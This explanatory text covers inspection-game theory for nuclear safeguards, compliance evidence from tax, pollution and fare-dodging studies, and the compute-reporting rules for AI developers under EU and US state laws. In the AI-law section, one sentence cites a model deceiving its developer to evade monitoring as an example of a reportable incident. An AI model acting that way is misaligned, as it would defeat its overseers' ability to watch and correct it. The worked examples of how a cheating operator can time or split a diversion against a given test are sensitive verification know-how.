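The operator should spread 3 kg over all the rooms but take 9 kg from a single room. The best strategy changes at about 3.9 kg, where the detection probability is only 36%. The rule that it changes at a detection probability of one half assumes that D is normally distributed, so the rule is unreliable for very small samples.

If the inspector checks two of the three rooms and the operator takes 6 kg from one, the sample misses that room a third of the time. No test with a 5% false alarm probability can then detect the diversion more than 68.3% of the time. Testing each room separately achieves 68.3%, and the sum test achieves 68.0%. Taking everything from one room is the operator's best plan against either test, so the sum test is only slightly worse here. The difference is larger in the store of 100 drums, where the sum includes the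 errors of many drums whose records were not falsified.

### Using both tests on the same sample

The inspector can run both tests, because they use the same measurements. Combining them is an old idea, and the IAEA's technical manual on safeguards statistics covers the overall detection probability when an inspector combines attribute tests with a test on MUF − D.

Krieger and Avenhaus (2019), in *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, compare, analytically and by simulation, plans that use item-by-item tests alone, the D statistic alone, or both. In *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) ask whether an inspector who uses both tests could check fewer items and still reach the required detection probability.

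The store of 100 drums suggests that this is possible. For a fair comparison, the two tests together should cause no more false alarms than the sum test did alone. The inspector can keep the item-by-item threshold at 1.5 kg and raise the sum test's threshold to 21.9 kg, so that the sum test gives a false alarm 2.5% of the time. An honest operator then has about a 5% chance of setting off at least one of the tests.

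| Drums falsified | Sum test alone | Both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 78% |
| 50 | 82% | 78% |
| 20 | 76% | 92% |
| 10 | 69% | 91% |
| 6 | 65% | 75% |

The probability of detecting an operator who takes a little from every drum falls by seven percentage points, because the threshold of the sum test is higher. But the lowest detection probability in the table rises from 65% to 75% without any extra measurements. An inspector satisfied with 65% could check 16 drums instead of 20.

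If the operator empties six drums, a sample of 20 contains none of them a quarter of the time, and the inspector then measures only drums whose records are true. A better way of combining the measurements therefore would not raise the 75% by much. To do better against this plan, the inspector has to check more drums, as in attribute sampling.

Both thresholds also depend on measurement errors that the inspector has to estimate from earlier inspections. Burr and colleagues simulated how well this works, using past pairs of operator and inspector measurements. In one example, they calculated how many items the inspector should check to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium with 95% probability. The calculated sample size was typically wrong by about 13 items when based on only four earlier pairs, and by six to eight items when based on larger sets. These errors can be larger than the saving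 of four drums in the example above.

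## From detection to deterrence

In the store of 100 drums, combining the two tests raised the lowest detection probability in the table to 75%. Whether that is enough to deter an operator from cheating depends on what the operator would gain and lose by it. The compliance game models this decision. The inspector chooses the false alarm probability α, and the operator chooses whether to cheat.

### When honesty pays

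An honest operator expects to lose fα, the cost of a false alarm times its probability. A cheating operator expects −b + (b + d)β. Honesty is therefore the better choice if

β < (b − fα)/(b + d)

The table applies this condition to three operators who each gain 1 from undetected cheating and lose 0.2 from a false alarm. The false alarm probability is 5%.

| Operator's loss if caught (b) | Highest β that keeps the operator honest | Detection probability needed |
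|---|---|---|
| 9 | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.25 | 19.2% | 80.8% |

A weak test can deter an operator with much to lose. The plan for the enrichment plant with three strata had a worst-case detection probability of only 11.2%, yet this would be just enough to deter the first operator. The 75% detection probability in the drum store would not deter the third operator, which risks only a quarter of what it stands to gain.

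In the store of 200 drums, an operator has to empty four, and a correctly recorded drum never causes an alarm. The inspector needs to check 6 drums to deter the first operator, 32 to deter the second and 66 to deter the third. Meeting the conventional target of 95% detection requires checking 105.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less attractive. If α rises from 5% to 20% and β stays the same, deterring the third operator requires a detection probability of 83% instead of 81%. The effect is small here because a false alarm harms the operator much less than successful cheating benefits it.

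The condition does not include an estimate of how likely the operator is to cheat, so an inspector can use it without suspecting anyone. This is a further answer to officials who feel that such calculations insult a treaty partner.

### Why certain honesty unravels

If neither side commits in advance, the operator always being honest is not an equilibrium, even when the test meets this condition. An inspector sure of the operator's honesty would stop raising alarms, since each one would be false and lower the inspector's payoff by e. The operator could then cheat safely.

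The problem arises because false alarms are costly. If false alarms are impossible, Avenhaus shows that honesty is an equilibrium whenever β is below b/(b + d). The inspector then has no reason to stop verifying, because Avenhaus's model does not count the cost of inspection. On Munich's trains each check costs money, so honesty is not an equilibrium there, even though a valid ticket never triggers a false alarm.

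When false alarms are possible and neither side commits in advance, the equilibrium is mixed. The inspector chooses the α at which the operator is indifferent between honesty and cheating:

β(α) = (b − fα)/(b + d)

On a graph with α on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical, the right-hand side is a straight line that starts at b/(b + d) and slopes gently downward. The operator prefers to cheat above the line and to be honest below it. The convex curve β(α) starts above the line, at β = 1, and ends below it, at β = 0, so the curve and the line cross exactly once. For a diversion of 8 kg from the reprocessing plant and an operator with b = 1, they cross at α = 2.3% and β = 49.8%.

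The operator's probability of cheating, q, has to make this α the inspector's best choice. If the inspector raises α slightly, a cheating operator is more likely to be detected, but an honest one suffers more false alarms. The two effects balance when

q/(1 − q) = e/((c − a)·s)

where s is the steepness of the curve at the crossing point. In the example, s is 7.3, which means that one more percentage point of false alarms buys 7.3 points of detection. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from undetected cheating (c), 0.5 from detected cheating (a) and 0.1 from a false alarm (e). The operator then cheats with a probability of 2.7%.

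The inspector's payoffs thus determine how often the operator cheats at a given crossing point. Avenhaus and Zamir illustrate this with their two-period game, in which an alarm causes the inspector the same loss whether or not it is false. When they made the inspector more reluctant to raise alarms, by increasing this loss from 10% to 90% of the loss from undetected cheating, the probability of cheating rose from 6% to 84%. The test's error rates hardly changed, with α at about 15% to 16% and β at 46%.

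### Announcing the alarm rule in advance

The inspector can escape this equilibrium by committing to an alarm rule before the operator decides. The idea comes from Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. He pointed out that an inspector can openly announce a randomised strategy, but an operator who has promised to obey the rules cannot openly threaten to break them.

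The table shows what happens if the inspector of the reprocessing plant announces α and sticks to it. The operator has b = 1, and the other payoffs are the same as before.

| Announced α | Operator's payoff if honest | Operator's payoff if it cheats | Operator's choice | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.002 | +0.256 | cheat | −0.814 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.043 | cheat | −0.761 |
| 2.31% | −0.005 | −0.005 | indifferent | −0.002 if the operator is honest |
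| 5% | −0.010 | −0.277 | honest | −0.005 |
| 20% | −0.040 | −0.753 | honest | −0.020 |

The inspector does best at the crossing point, 2.31%, provided the indifferent operator chooses honesty. Von Stengel explains why the operator must do so in equilibrium. If the operator cheated at that point, the inspector could make honesty strictly better for the operator by announcing a very slightly higher α, with almost no loss to itself. But the inspector could always improve on that α by choosing one a little closer to the crossing point, so it would have no best announcement. Cheating at the crossing point therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium.

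Both games therefore lead to the same point on the β(α) curve. Without commitment, the operator cheats with a probability of 2.7%. Commitment eliminates the cheating and raises the inspector's expected payoff from −0.022 to −0.002, while the operator's payoff stays the same. *Decision procedures for safeguards systems* (1990) states the general result that the operator is certain to behave legally if the inspector announces the procedure, but cheats with positive probability otherwise.

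In practice, an inspector would not want to rely on an operator who is indifferent between honesty and cheating, so Avenhaus and Zamir recommend a slightly stricter rule than the equilibrium rule. If the inspector announces a false alarm probability α of 2.5%, the operator expects a payoff of −0.005 from honesty and −0.03 from cheating. The extra false alarms reduce the inspector's payoff by only 0.0002, while setting α slightly too low reduces it by about 0.76.

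The same reasoning applies if the inspector collects data over many periods. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) let the inspector announce a complete procedure for all periods before the first measurement. If the timing of an alarm doesn't affect the payoffs, only the overall α and β matter, and the equation for the crossing point is the same as for a single test. For an endless sequence of periods in which timing does matter, they show that under suitable assumptions the inspector can judge a procedure by the average time until an alarm when the operator is honest, which should be long, and the average time until an alarm when it cheats, which should be short. Engineers already use both averages to monitor production processes.

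Commitment cannot make up for having too few inspections. The smallest version of Dresher's game has two periods and one inspection, which the inspector uses in the first period with a probability of one third. In this example, the operator loses as much from a detected violation as it gains from an undetected one, and the inspector loses half as much from a detected violation as from an undetected one. By von Stengel's formulas, the operator violates in the first period with a probability of two thirds if the inspector has made no commitment. If the inspector commits to the same one-third chance, the operator waits, then violates safely in the second period if the inspection took place in the first. Commitment halves the inspector's expected loss from 0.67 to 0.33, but the operator still gets away with a violation one time in three.

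Avenhaus and Krieger give an example in which the inspector may be unable to deter cheating by announcing a false-alarm probability α. The inspector makes one visit during the year, which may miss a violation, and a full inspection at the end of the year, which detects every violation. An operator who cheats gains d per year until detection and loses 6 when detected. An honest operator loses 1.5 from a false alarm. If d is 9, any sufficiently high α makes honesty the better choice. If d is 12, only a middle range of α works, because an honest operator loses too much from very frequent false alarms. If d is 14, the operator cheats whatever α the inspector announces, so deterrence requires more visits or heavier sanctions.

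### When the inspector does not know the payoffs

The inspector must know b, d and f to find the crossing point, but nobody can measure them for a state. Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir addressed this problem in a 1991 paper on inspector leadership with incomplete information.

Suppose the inspector of the reprocessing plant does not know whether the operator is cautious (b = 1) or bold (b = 0.25). An α of 2.3% is enough to deter a cautious operator, but deterring a bold one requires 14.1%. Under the strict rule (α = 14.1%), the inspector deters both types and loses 0.014 to false alarms. Under the lenient rule (α = 2.3%), the inspector loses only 0.002 if the operator is cautious, but 0.75 if it is bold. The strict rule is therefore better if the probability of a bold operator exceeds about 1.6%.

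The inspector only needs to judge whether that probability is above or below 1.6%. But the inspector's uncertainty hurts a cautious operator, which suffers six times as many false alarms as it would if the inspector knew its payoffs. The strict rule would be harder to justify if false alarms did more damage to the inspector.

An inspector can still choose the best test for a given α without knowing the payoffs. A test designed as if the operator were certain to cheat is also the best test for deterrence, because it has the lowest β.

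Avenhaus and Krieger find the same result in several games about the timing of inspections. In one of them, a full inspection at the end of the year detects every violation, and the inspector can make one extra visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. Against an operator who is certain to cheat, the inspector does best to choose these dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The expected time until detection is then at most 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months. If the penalty exceeds what the operator gains in that time, the same probabilities make honesty the operator's best choice.

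Knowing the payoffs would give this inspector more freedom, though. If the penalty is worth slightly more than two quarters of gain, the inspector can announce a visit at mid-year. No violation can then last longer than two quarters, so none is worthwhile. Avenhaus and Krieger call the set of all plans that deter violations the "cone of deterrence", a term they credit to Marc Kilgour.

### Whether a heavier penalty reduces cheating

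In the mixed equilibrium, if a heavier penalty changes only the operator's payoffs, the operator cheats as often as before and the inspector inspects less. This happens because the operator's probability of cheating has to make the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so it depends on the inspector's payoffs. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this odd result widely known in 1989.

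The Munich example shows that the effect of a larger fine depends on who receives it. With the original fine of €60, inspectors check one passenger in 20, and passengers dodge the fare on one trip in 40. If the fine doubles and the transport company keeps the money, the company checks one passenger in 40, and passengers dodge on one trip in 80. If the extra €60 goes to the state instead, checks still fall to one in 40, but passengers continue to dodge on one trip in 40, because each successful check brings the company the same €60 as before.

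The paradox can also arise in data verification. Suppose the inspector of the reprocessing plant has a fixed test with an α of 5% and can only decide whether to use it. In Avenhaus's formula for this case, the probability of cheating does not depend on b. The result changes if the inspector can adjust the alarm threshold, as the table shows.

| Loss if caught (b) | Fixed test: how often the inspector uses it | Fixed test: probability of cheating | Adjustable threshold: α | Adjustable threshold: probability of cheating |
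|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | always | 100% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| 1 | 79% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 9 | 16% | 1.5% | 0.05% | 0.2% |

With the fixed test, the operator with b = 0.25 always cheats because the test is too weak to deter it. Once the penalty is high enough for the test to deter cheating, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 makes the inspector use the test far less often but does not reduce cheating.

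With an adjustable threshold, a heavier penalty reduces both false alarms and cheating. The crossing point moves to a lower α, where the β(α) curve is steeper, so the same increase in false alarms brings a larger increase in detection. The inspector would therefore want to raise α unless cheating were rarer, so cheating has to fall to keep the inspector at the crossing point. Avenhaus and Zamir note an extreme exception. If the inspector has no data and can only raise alarms at random, β(α) is a straight line, equally steep everywhere, and the penalty has no effect on cheating. With the payoffs used here, the operator would cheat one time in six at any penalty.

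Raising the penalty for an alarm can reduce cheating but increase undetected cheating. In Avenhaus and Zamir's two-period game, with a moderate loss from delay, the operator cheats with a probability of 86% when the penalty is 0.4 times the gain from success, and 54% when it is 2.8 times the gain. But at the higher penalty the inspector raises far fewer alarms and misses 70% of the diversions instead of 12%. The probability that the operator cheats and escapes detection therefore rises from 11% to 38%. It falls again at still higher penalties, but only to 35% when the penalty is six times the gain.

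Critics of Tsebelis questioned whether a single encounter between two players who move at the same time is a good model of law enforcement. Inspector leadership removes the assumption that they move at the same time. If the inspector announces α and the operator then responds, the operator does not cheat at any of the three penalties in the table. A heavier penalty then benefits honest operators, because the inspector can deter cheating with fewer false alarms.

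### Whether the operator believes the announcement

Leadership works only if the inspector does what it announced, and the inspector has a reason not to. Once the operator responds by reporting honestly, all alarms are false, and the inspector would prefer to ignore them. If the operator expects this, the announcement has no effect, and both sides return to the mixed equilibrium.

An inspector can make the promise more credible by giving up discretion. Von Stengel describes using a "roulette wheel" or other random device to decide whether to inspect, with a probability the operator can verify. A published threshold that automatically triggers an investigation would similarly remove discretion over how to respond to alarms. Avenhaus and Okada report that several international safeguards systems notify operators of their inspection procedures.

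An operator can also check the announcement against experience. If α is 2.3% and the plant closes a balance every month, an honest operator should see a false alarm about once every three and a half years. If the monthly results were independent, the chance of ten years without one would be only 6%. An operator who had gone that long without a false alarm would have good reason to suspect that the inspector was ignoring alarms.

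Even a credible commitment is not always an advantage. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) studies violations that the authority can see before it investigates, such as an oil spill from an unknown ship. The authority can commit to investigating all spills equally hard, or wait and adapt its effort to the size of the spill. Waiting gives polluters a reason to keep their spills small to attract less attention. Leshem and Tabbach show that waiting is better when the sanction is low enough, because the threat of investigation then has little influence on polluters. Commitment is better when the marginal cost of investigating rises slowly.

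Their result assumes that the authority cannot commit to a rule that varies with the size of the violation, so it is a weak argument against leadership in data verification. There, the inspector does not see a falsification before checking, and an alarm rule already specifies different responses to different measurements. The result matters more after an alarm, when the inspector has to decide how thoroughly to investigate a discrepancy of a given size.

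### What a fixed detection target assumes

The IAEA does not calculate α and β from the payoffs of each state. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, it fixes the non-detection probability, and it does not vary this figure even with the number of interim inspections. Yet they also quote its aim as the "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". A detection target serves that aim only under certain assumptions about the payoffs, which we can find by solving the condition for honesty for b:

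b > (dβ + fα)/(1 − β)

If false alarms are negligible, a target detection probability of 95% deters any operator whose loss from detection is more than one nineteenth of its gain from success. At 50%, the loss has to exceed the gain, and at 20%, it has to be more than four times the gain. A high target thus guards against operators who would lose little from detection compared with what they would gain from success.

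A uniform target treats all operators as if they had the same ratio of loss to gain. Suppose two operators each run a store of 200 drums, with d = 1 for both, but b = 9 for the first and b = 0.25 for the second. A target of 50% requires 32 checks in each store, 64 in total, and deters only the first operator. With 6 checks in the first store and 66 in the second, 72 in total, the inspector could deter both. But the inspector would then have to say openly which operator it considers more likely to be tempted, and defend that estimate.

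Avenhaus and Krieger call an inspection system effective if honesty is the operator's equilibrium strategy, and efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost. By this definition, a detection probability alone is not enough to tell whether a system is effective. In the example, the 50% target is ineffective in one store and inefficient in the other.

The calculation also assumes that punishment follows detection. The IAEA can report a violation, but governments and the UN Security Council decide on sanctions. Suppose sanctions would harm the operator as much as successful cheating would benefit it, but follow only half of detected violations. In the other half, the operator keeps its gain. A detected cheat then breaks even on average, so b is zero. No detection probability can deter this operator, because even certain detection would leave it no worse off than honesty.

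## How people and firms respond to inspection

The condition for honesty compares what an operator gains by cheating with what it expects to lose, so it predicts behaviour only if operators make that comparison. Confirmed treaty violations are too rare to test whether they do, so the evidence comes from laboratory volunteers, taxpayers, polluting factories and passengers on Munich's public transport.

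### Theft and inspection in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play an inspection game for real money at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from each other, and the other half were inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, a computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check one person and earned 10 if that person had stolen. The penalty for a detected thief was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points in the other 15.

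The equilibrium follows from the same reasoning as in the ticket example. Potential thieves are indifferent when the probability of inspection times the penalty equals 5 points, which gives an inspection rate of 83% at the low penalty and 20% at the high one. Inspectors are indifferent when the theft rate times 10 points equals 5, which gives a theft rate of 50% at both penalties. The table compares these predictions with what people did, and each range in it covers the middle half of the averages for the 15 rounds.

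| | Equilibrium | Observed, low penalty first | Observed, high penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The penalty paradox was weaker among real people than in theory. The heavier penalty reduced inspections, but by much less than predicted. It also reduced theft, which in equilibrium it should not do.

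Both sides did respond to money. At the low penalty, a thief could expect to lose at most 3.8 points (64% of 6) for a gain of 5, so theft was profitable on average, and most people stole. At the high penalty, the expected loss was at least 7.8 points, and theft became less common. But a third to a half of the participants still stole in a typical round, when the expected penalty was 1.5 to 3 times the gain. An inspector who set the detection probability just above the break-even point would have deterred far fewer of these people than the condition for honesty predicts.

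Some participants may have misjudged the risk, because nobody announced an inspection rate and they saw only whether their own inspector had checked them. At a 35% rate, one person in nine will go five rounds without a check and may conclude that checks are rare. Announcing a rate that the operator can verify, as inspector leadership requires, would remove this error.

Rauhut and Junker explain the results with a simulation in which each player's estimate of the other side's behaviour is based on past rounds. When the simulated players always chose the more profitable action, their average behaviour over 1,000 rounds matched the equilibrium, even though the simulation gave them no information about each other's payoffs. When noise made up about half of each decision, the simulation matched the behaviour of the people in Leipzig. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because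 humans are imperfect strategists, but they acknowledge that the simulation's results depend on the kind of noise they chose. The simulation also leaves out moral objections to stealing, so its good fit does not rule out a moral explanation for some of the honesty.

Rauhut's other experiments gave similar results. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime*, cites an experiment from *Higher Punishment, Less Control* (Rauhut, 2009) as confirmation that heavier penalties lead to fewer inspections rather than less crime. The data from the study with Junker, however, support only the claim about inspections. The 2015 experiment, with 200 participants, changed the inspectors' incentives instead. In equilibrium, a higher reward for catching thieves should reduce theft and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Theft did fall, but inspections also rose. Participants responded to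 the other side's incentives, as the theory requires, but also directly to their own.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for people who break a rule with bonuses for people who keep it. In theory, bonuses increase violations because an inspector who has to pay them has less reason to check. For example, if an inspector pays 5 points for each check and earns 10 for each violation found, the equilibrium violation rate is 50%. If the inspector also collects a fine of 10 points from each violator caught, checking becomes more attractive and the violation rate falls to 25%. If the inspector instead pays a bonus of 5 points to each honest person checked, the rate rises to 67%. In the experiment, fines deterred violations, but bonuses affected compliance much less than predicted.

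### Income that only the taxpayer reports

A tax return is more like a plant's inventory list than a theft game is, because it consists of self-reported figures that an authority checks in part. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of over 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

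Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority, so a taxpayer who understates them will almost certainly be caught. Only the taxpayer reports other income, such as earnings from self-employment. The auditors found that people evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that third parties had reported, but on roughly 40% of the income that only they had reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters both increased the self-reported income in later returns, but had no effect on the income that third parties also reported.

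Both kinds of income were subject to the same penalties in the same country, but their probabilities of detection were very different. The result therefore fits the condition for honesty well and counts against the idea that Danes report truthfully out of habit. The 40% is probably an underestimate, since auditors do not find everything.

Third-party figures protect only the entries they cover. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied firms in Ecuador that the tax authority had told about mismatches between their reported revenue and other records. The firms raised their reported revenue, but for every extra dollar they also reported 96 cents of extra costs, so their taxable profit rose by only 4 cents. A plant operator does the same when he uses unverified discards to adjust the material unaccounted for (MUF).

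Audits do not always change later behaviour. Pakistan ran a programme that randomly selected firms for audit from all those filing value-added tax returns. In *Detection Without Deterrence*, Best, Shah and Waseem (2021) found that almost a third of the firms evaded tax, and that these firms evaded over 40% on average. The audits uncovered large sums but did not reduce later evasion.

This differs from the Danish result, but an inspection game is compatible with both. In the model, a past audit matters only if it changes what the operator expects from the next one, so it has no effect on an operator who already knows the audit rate and the penalty. The results may differ because Danish taxpayers, unlike Pakistani firms, concluded that another audit was likely.

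Other firms seem to have known less than the model assumes. Holz and colleagues worked with the tax authority of the Dominican Republic to send messages to more than 56,000 firms and 28,000 self-employed people. Messages that drew attention to prison sentences or the public naming of evaders had large effects, mainly because recipients claimed fewer exemptions. The messages did not change the penalties, so either recipients had not been thinking about them before, or they took the message as a sign that the authority was watching them.

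### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. The plant pays the auditor, who may falsify the figures for the plant's benefit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a change to this system over two years at 473 plants, most of them textile factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

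Under the old system, plants paid about $480 for an audit that would have cost roughly $800 to carry out properly at a textile factory, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements. For about half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
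- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measured ones, and ranged from $700 to $1,050.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured emissions at a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit and had put 73% in a narrow band just below it. According to the new measurements, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in the band.

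Auditors who invent a reading evidently choose one that will not attract attention. The cluster of reports just below the limit did not prove this by itself, because a factory that cleans its emissions only as much as required would produce a similar one. Only the second set of measurements could distinguish the two explanations.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported higher emissions at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement was therefore not due to the new system attracting auditors who were more honest.

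The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that the re-measurement and the accuracy bonus both mattered. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-measured one of their plants, presumably because they realised that their work under that system might be checked too.

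Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. By the researchers' estimate, taking real measurements cost an auditor about $520 more than before, while the average fee rose by about $420. An auditor would have earned more by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings, as long as nobody noticed.

The plants also cut their emissions. About six months after the last audits, emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues note that the board reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Plants slightly above it risked little from an honest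 report, so the condition for honesty would not predict much improvement there.

### Ticket inspection in Munich

In the Munich example, Avenhaus compared an equilibrium formula with an inspectorate's actual practice, which is rarely done. The formula roughly matched the checking rate but not the revenue. In equilibrium, the fines should cover the cost of the checks, however many are made, but in Munich they covered only about half.

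With the illustrative prices used earlier, this shortfall would mean inspectors caught a dodger in one check out of 80 instead of one in 40. If habitual dodgers who recognise inspectors avoid half the checks, their expected fine is half the fare, so dodging is cheaper for them than buying a ticket even though the average checking rate is right.

Avenhaus also suggests that inspectors paid too little attention to differences among passengers in how often, when and for how long they travel. He recommends dividing the traffic into strata and checking more where cheating is more profitable, as inspectors do for nuclear inventories. He also found that including passengers who have left their monthly tickets at home makes no significant difference to the results.

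Avenhaus's model leaves out morality. Inspectors would also find few fare dodgers if almost all passengers paid on principle, so the revenue figure does not show that these explanations are correct. The evidence is thin, because it consists of a rough match for one city and a treasurer's complaint in a newspaper.

### States and large companies

These results do not affect the guaranteed detection probabilities from the earlier sections, because an operator who plans badly is easier to catch. The compliance game, however, does depend on human behaviour.

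The laboratory evidence transfers poorly to a government that is considering diverting a bomb's worth of plutonium. The simulated players in Rauhut and Junker's study reached the equilibrium by learning from many rounds, and the people in Leipzig had 15 rounds at each penalty, but the government has no such practice. Unlike the volunteers, it can have experts work out the risks, but its leaders may still misjudge how good the inspectors are or what other countries would do. The mixed equilibrium is especially hard to apply to a single decision. A cheating probability of 2.7% can describe how a thousand passengers behave, but for one state it describes at most the inspector's uncertainty.

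Some evidence suggests that larger firms take the risk of punishment more seriously. In Pakistan, audits found missing tax equal to only 7% of reported tax among the largest quarter of firms, but more than 100% in the three smaller size groups. In the Dominican Republic, larger firms responded considerably more to the messages about penalties. But large firms may also be better at hiding evasion from auditors, and 7% of a large firm's tax bill can be more than a small firm's entire bill.

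Newer projects study firms more directly. In *Fraud Detection Under Limited State Capacity*, Czajka, Sarr and Stein (2025) registered a trial that ran in Senegal from 2020 to 2023. It studied how to deter the largest firms from misreporting the third-party data that the tax authority uses to check others. In Sweden, the project *Who Evades Taxes and How Does Tax Auditing Affect Compliance*, funded by Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, combines random audits of individuals and firms with data on who owns the firms.

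The field studies also measure success by averages, which suits taxes and pollution. Under Gujarat's new system, about 5% of readings were still falsely reported as within the limit, but the air and water benefited from the other 95%. Averages do not suit nuclear inspection, because honest reporting at many plants does not make up for one successful diversion.

Finally, the people and firms in these studies faced an authority that could punish them. Gujarat's pollution board had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. The IAEA has no comparable power over a state, so a government may expect a much smaller loss from detection than a textile factory does, even if it weighs its risks as carefully as the model assumes.

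## The figures AI developers report and what they can be checked against

Developers of large AI models must now also report on themselves to authorities that can fine them. The reported figure most like a plant's nuclear inventory is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers use it as a threshold because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

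### What four laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Developers of smaller general-purpose models must also document their training compute, training time, energy consumption and evaluation results, although the Act exempts some open-source models. According to the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, receives this documentation only on request.

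Three US states regulate models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. None of these laws requires developers to disclose their training compute. A developer uses the figure only to determine whether the law applies, so a developer that puts its figure below the threshold files nothing that anyone could check.

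Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

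| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Training compute | Reported above 10²⁵ FLOP, otherwise on request | Threshold only | Threshold only | Threshold only |
| Evaluation results | On request | Published summaries | Published summaries | Published summaries |
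| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Commission may demand documents and test models | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum penalty for a first violation in any of the three states. All three states also prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception protects an honest developer whose figures turn out to be wrong.

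### Who may check the reports

The Commission has had the power to investigate and fine developers since 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can first request documents, and it can fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can also test the model itself. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

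*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission conducts such tests. The Commission may demand access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the computers that host the model. It can hire independent experts, after considering whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which makes it harder for the developer to adapt the model to the test.

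These powers are better suited to checking a finished model than to checking how much compute the developer used to train it. Nobody can recount the operations in a training run after it ends, whereas an inspector can reweigh a drum of uranium a year later. An inspector can count a model's parameters from its weights, but can't tell from them how much data the developer used for training. An independent check of compute therefore depends on records made during training, such as cloud bills, electricity readings or logs on the chips.

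Illinois relies on auditors instead. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first to require independent audits of developers of the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer hires the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Under the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report on compliance and internal controls but, unlike the engineers in the Gujarat trial, does not have to repeat any measurements. The audit covers the developer's safety framework and published reports, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate section.

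New York's law lets the state's new oversight office add reporting requirements by regulation, so the office could ask for compute figures without a new law.

### How accurate a compute estimate must be

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips N, the time in seconds L, each chip's peak speed H and the average share of that speed the chips achieve, U:

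C = N·L·H·U

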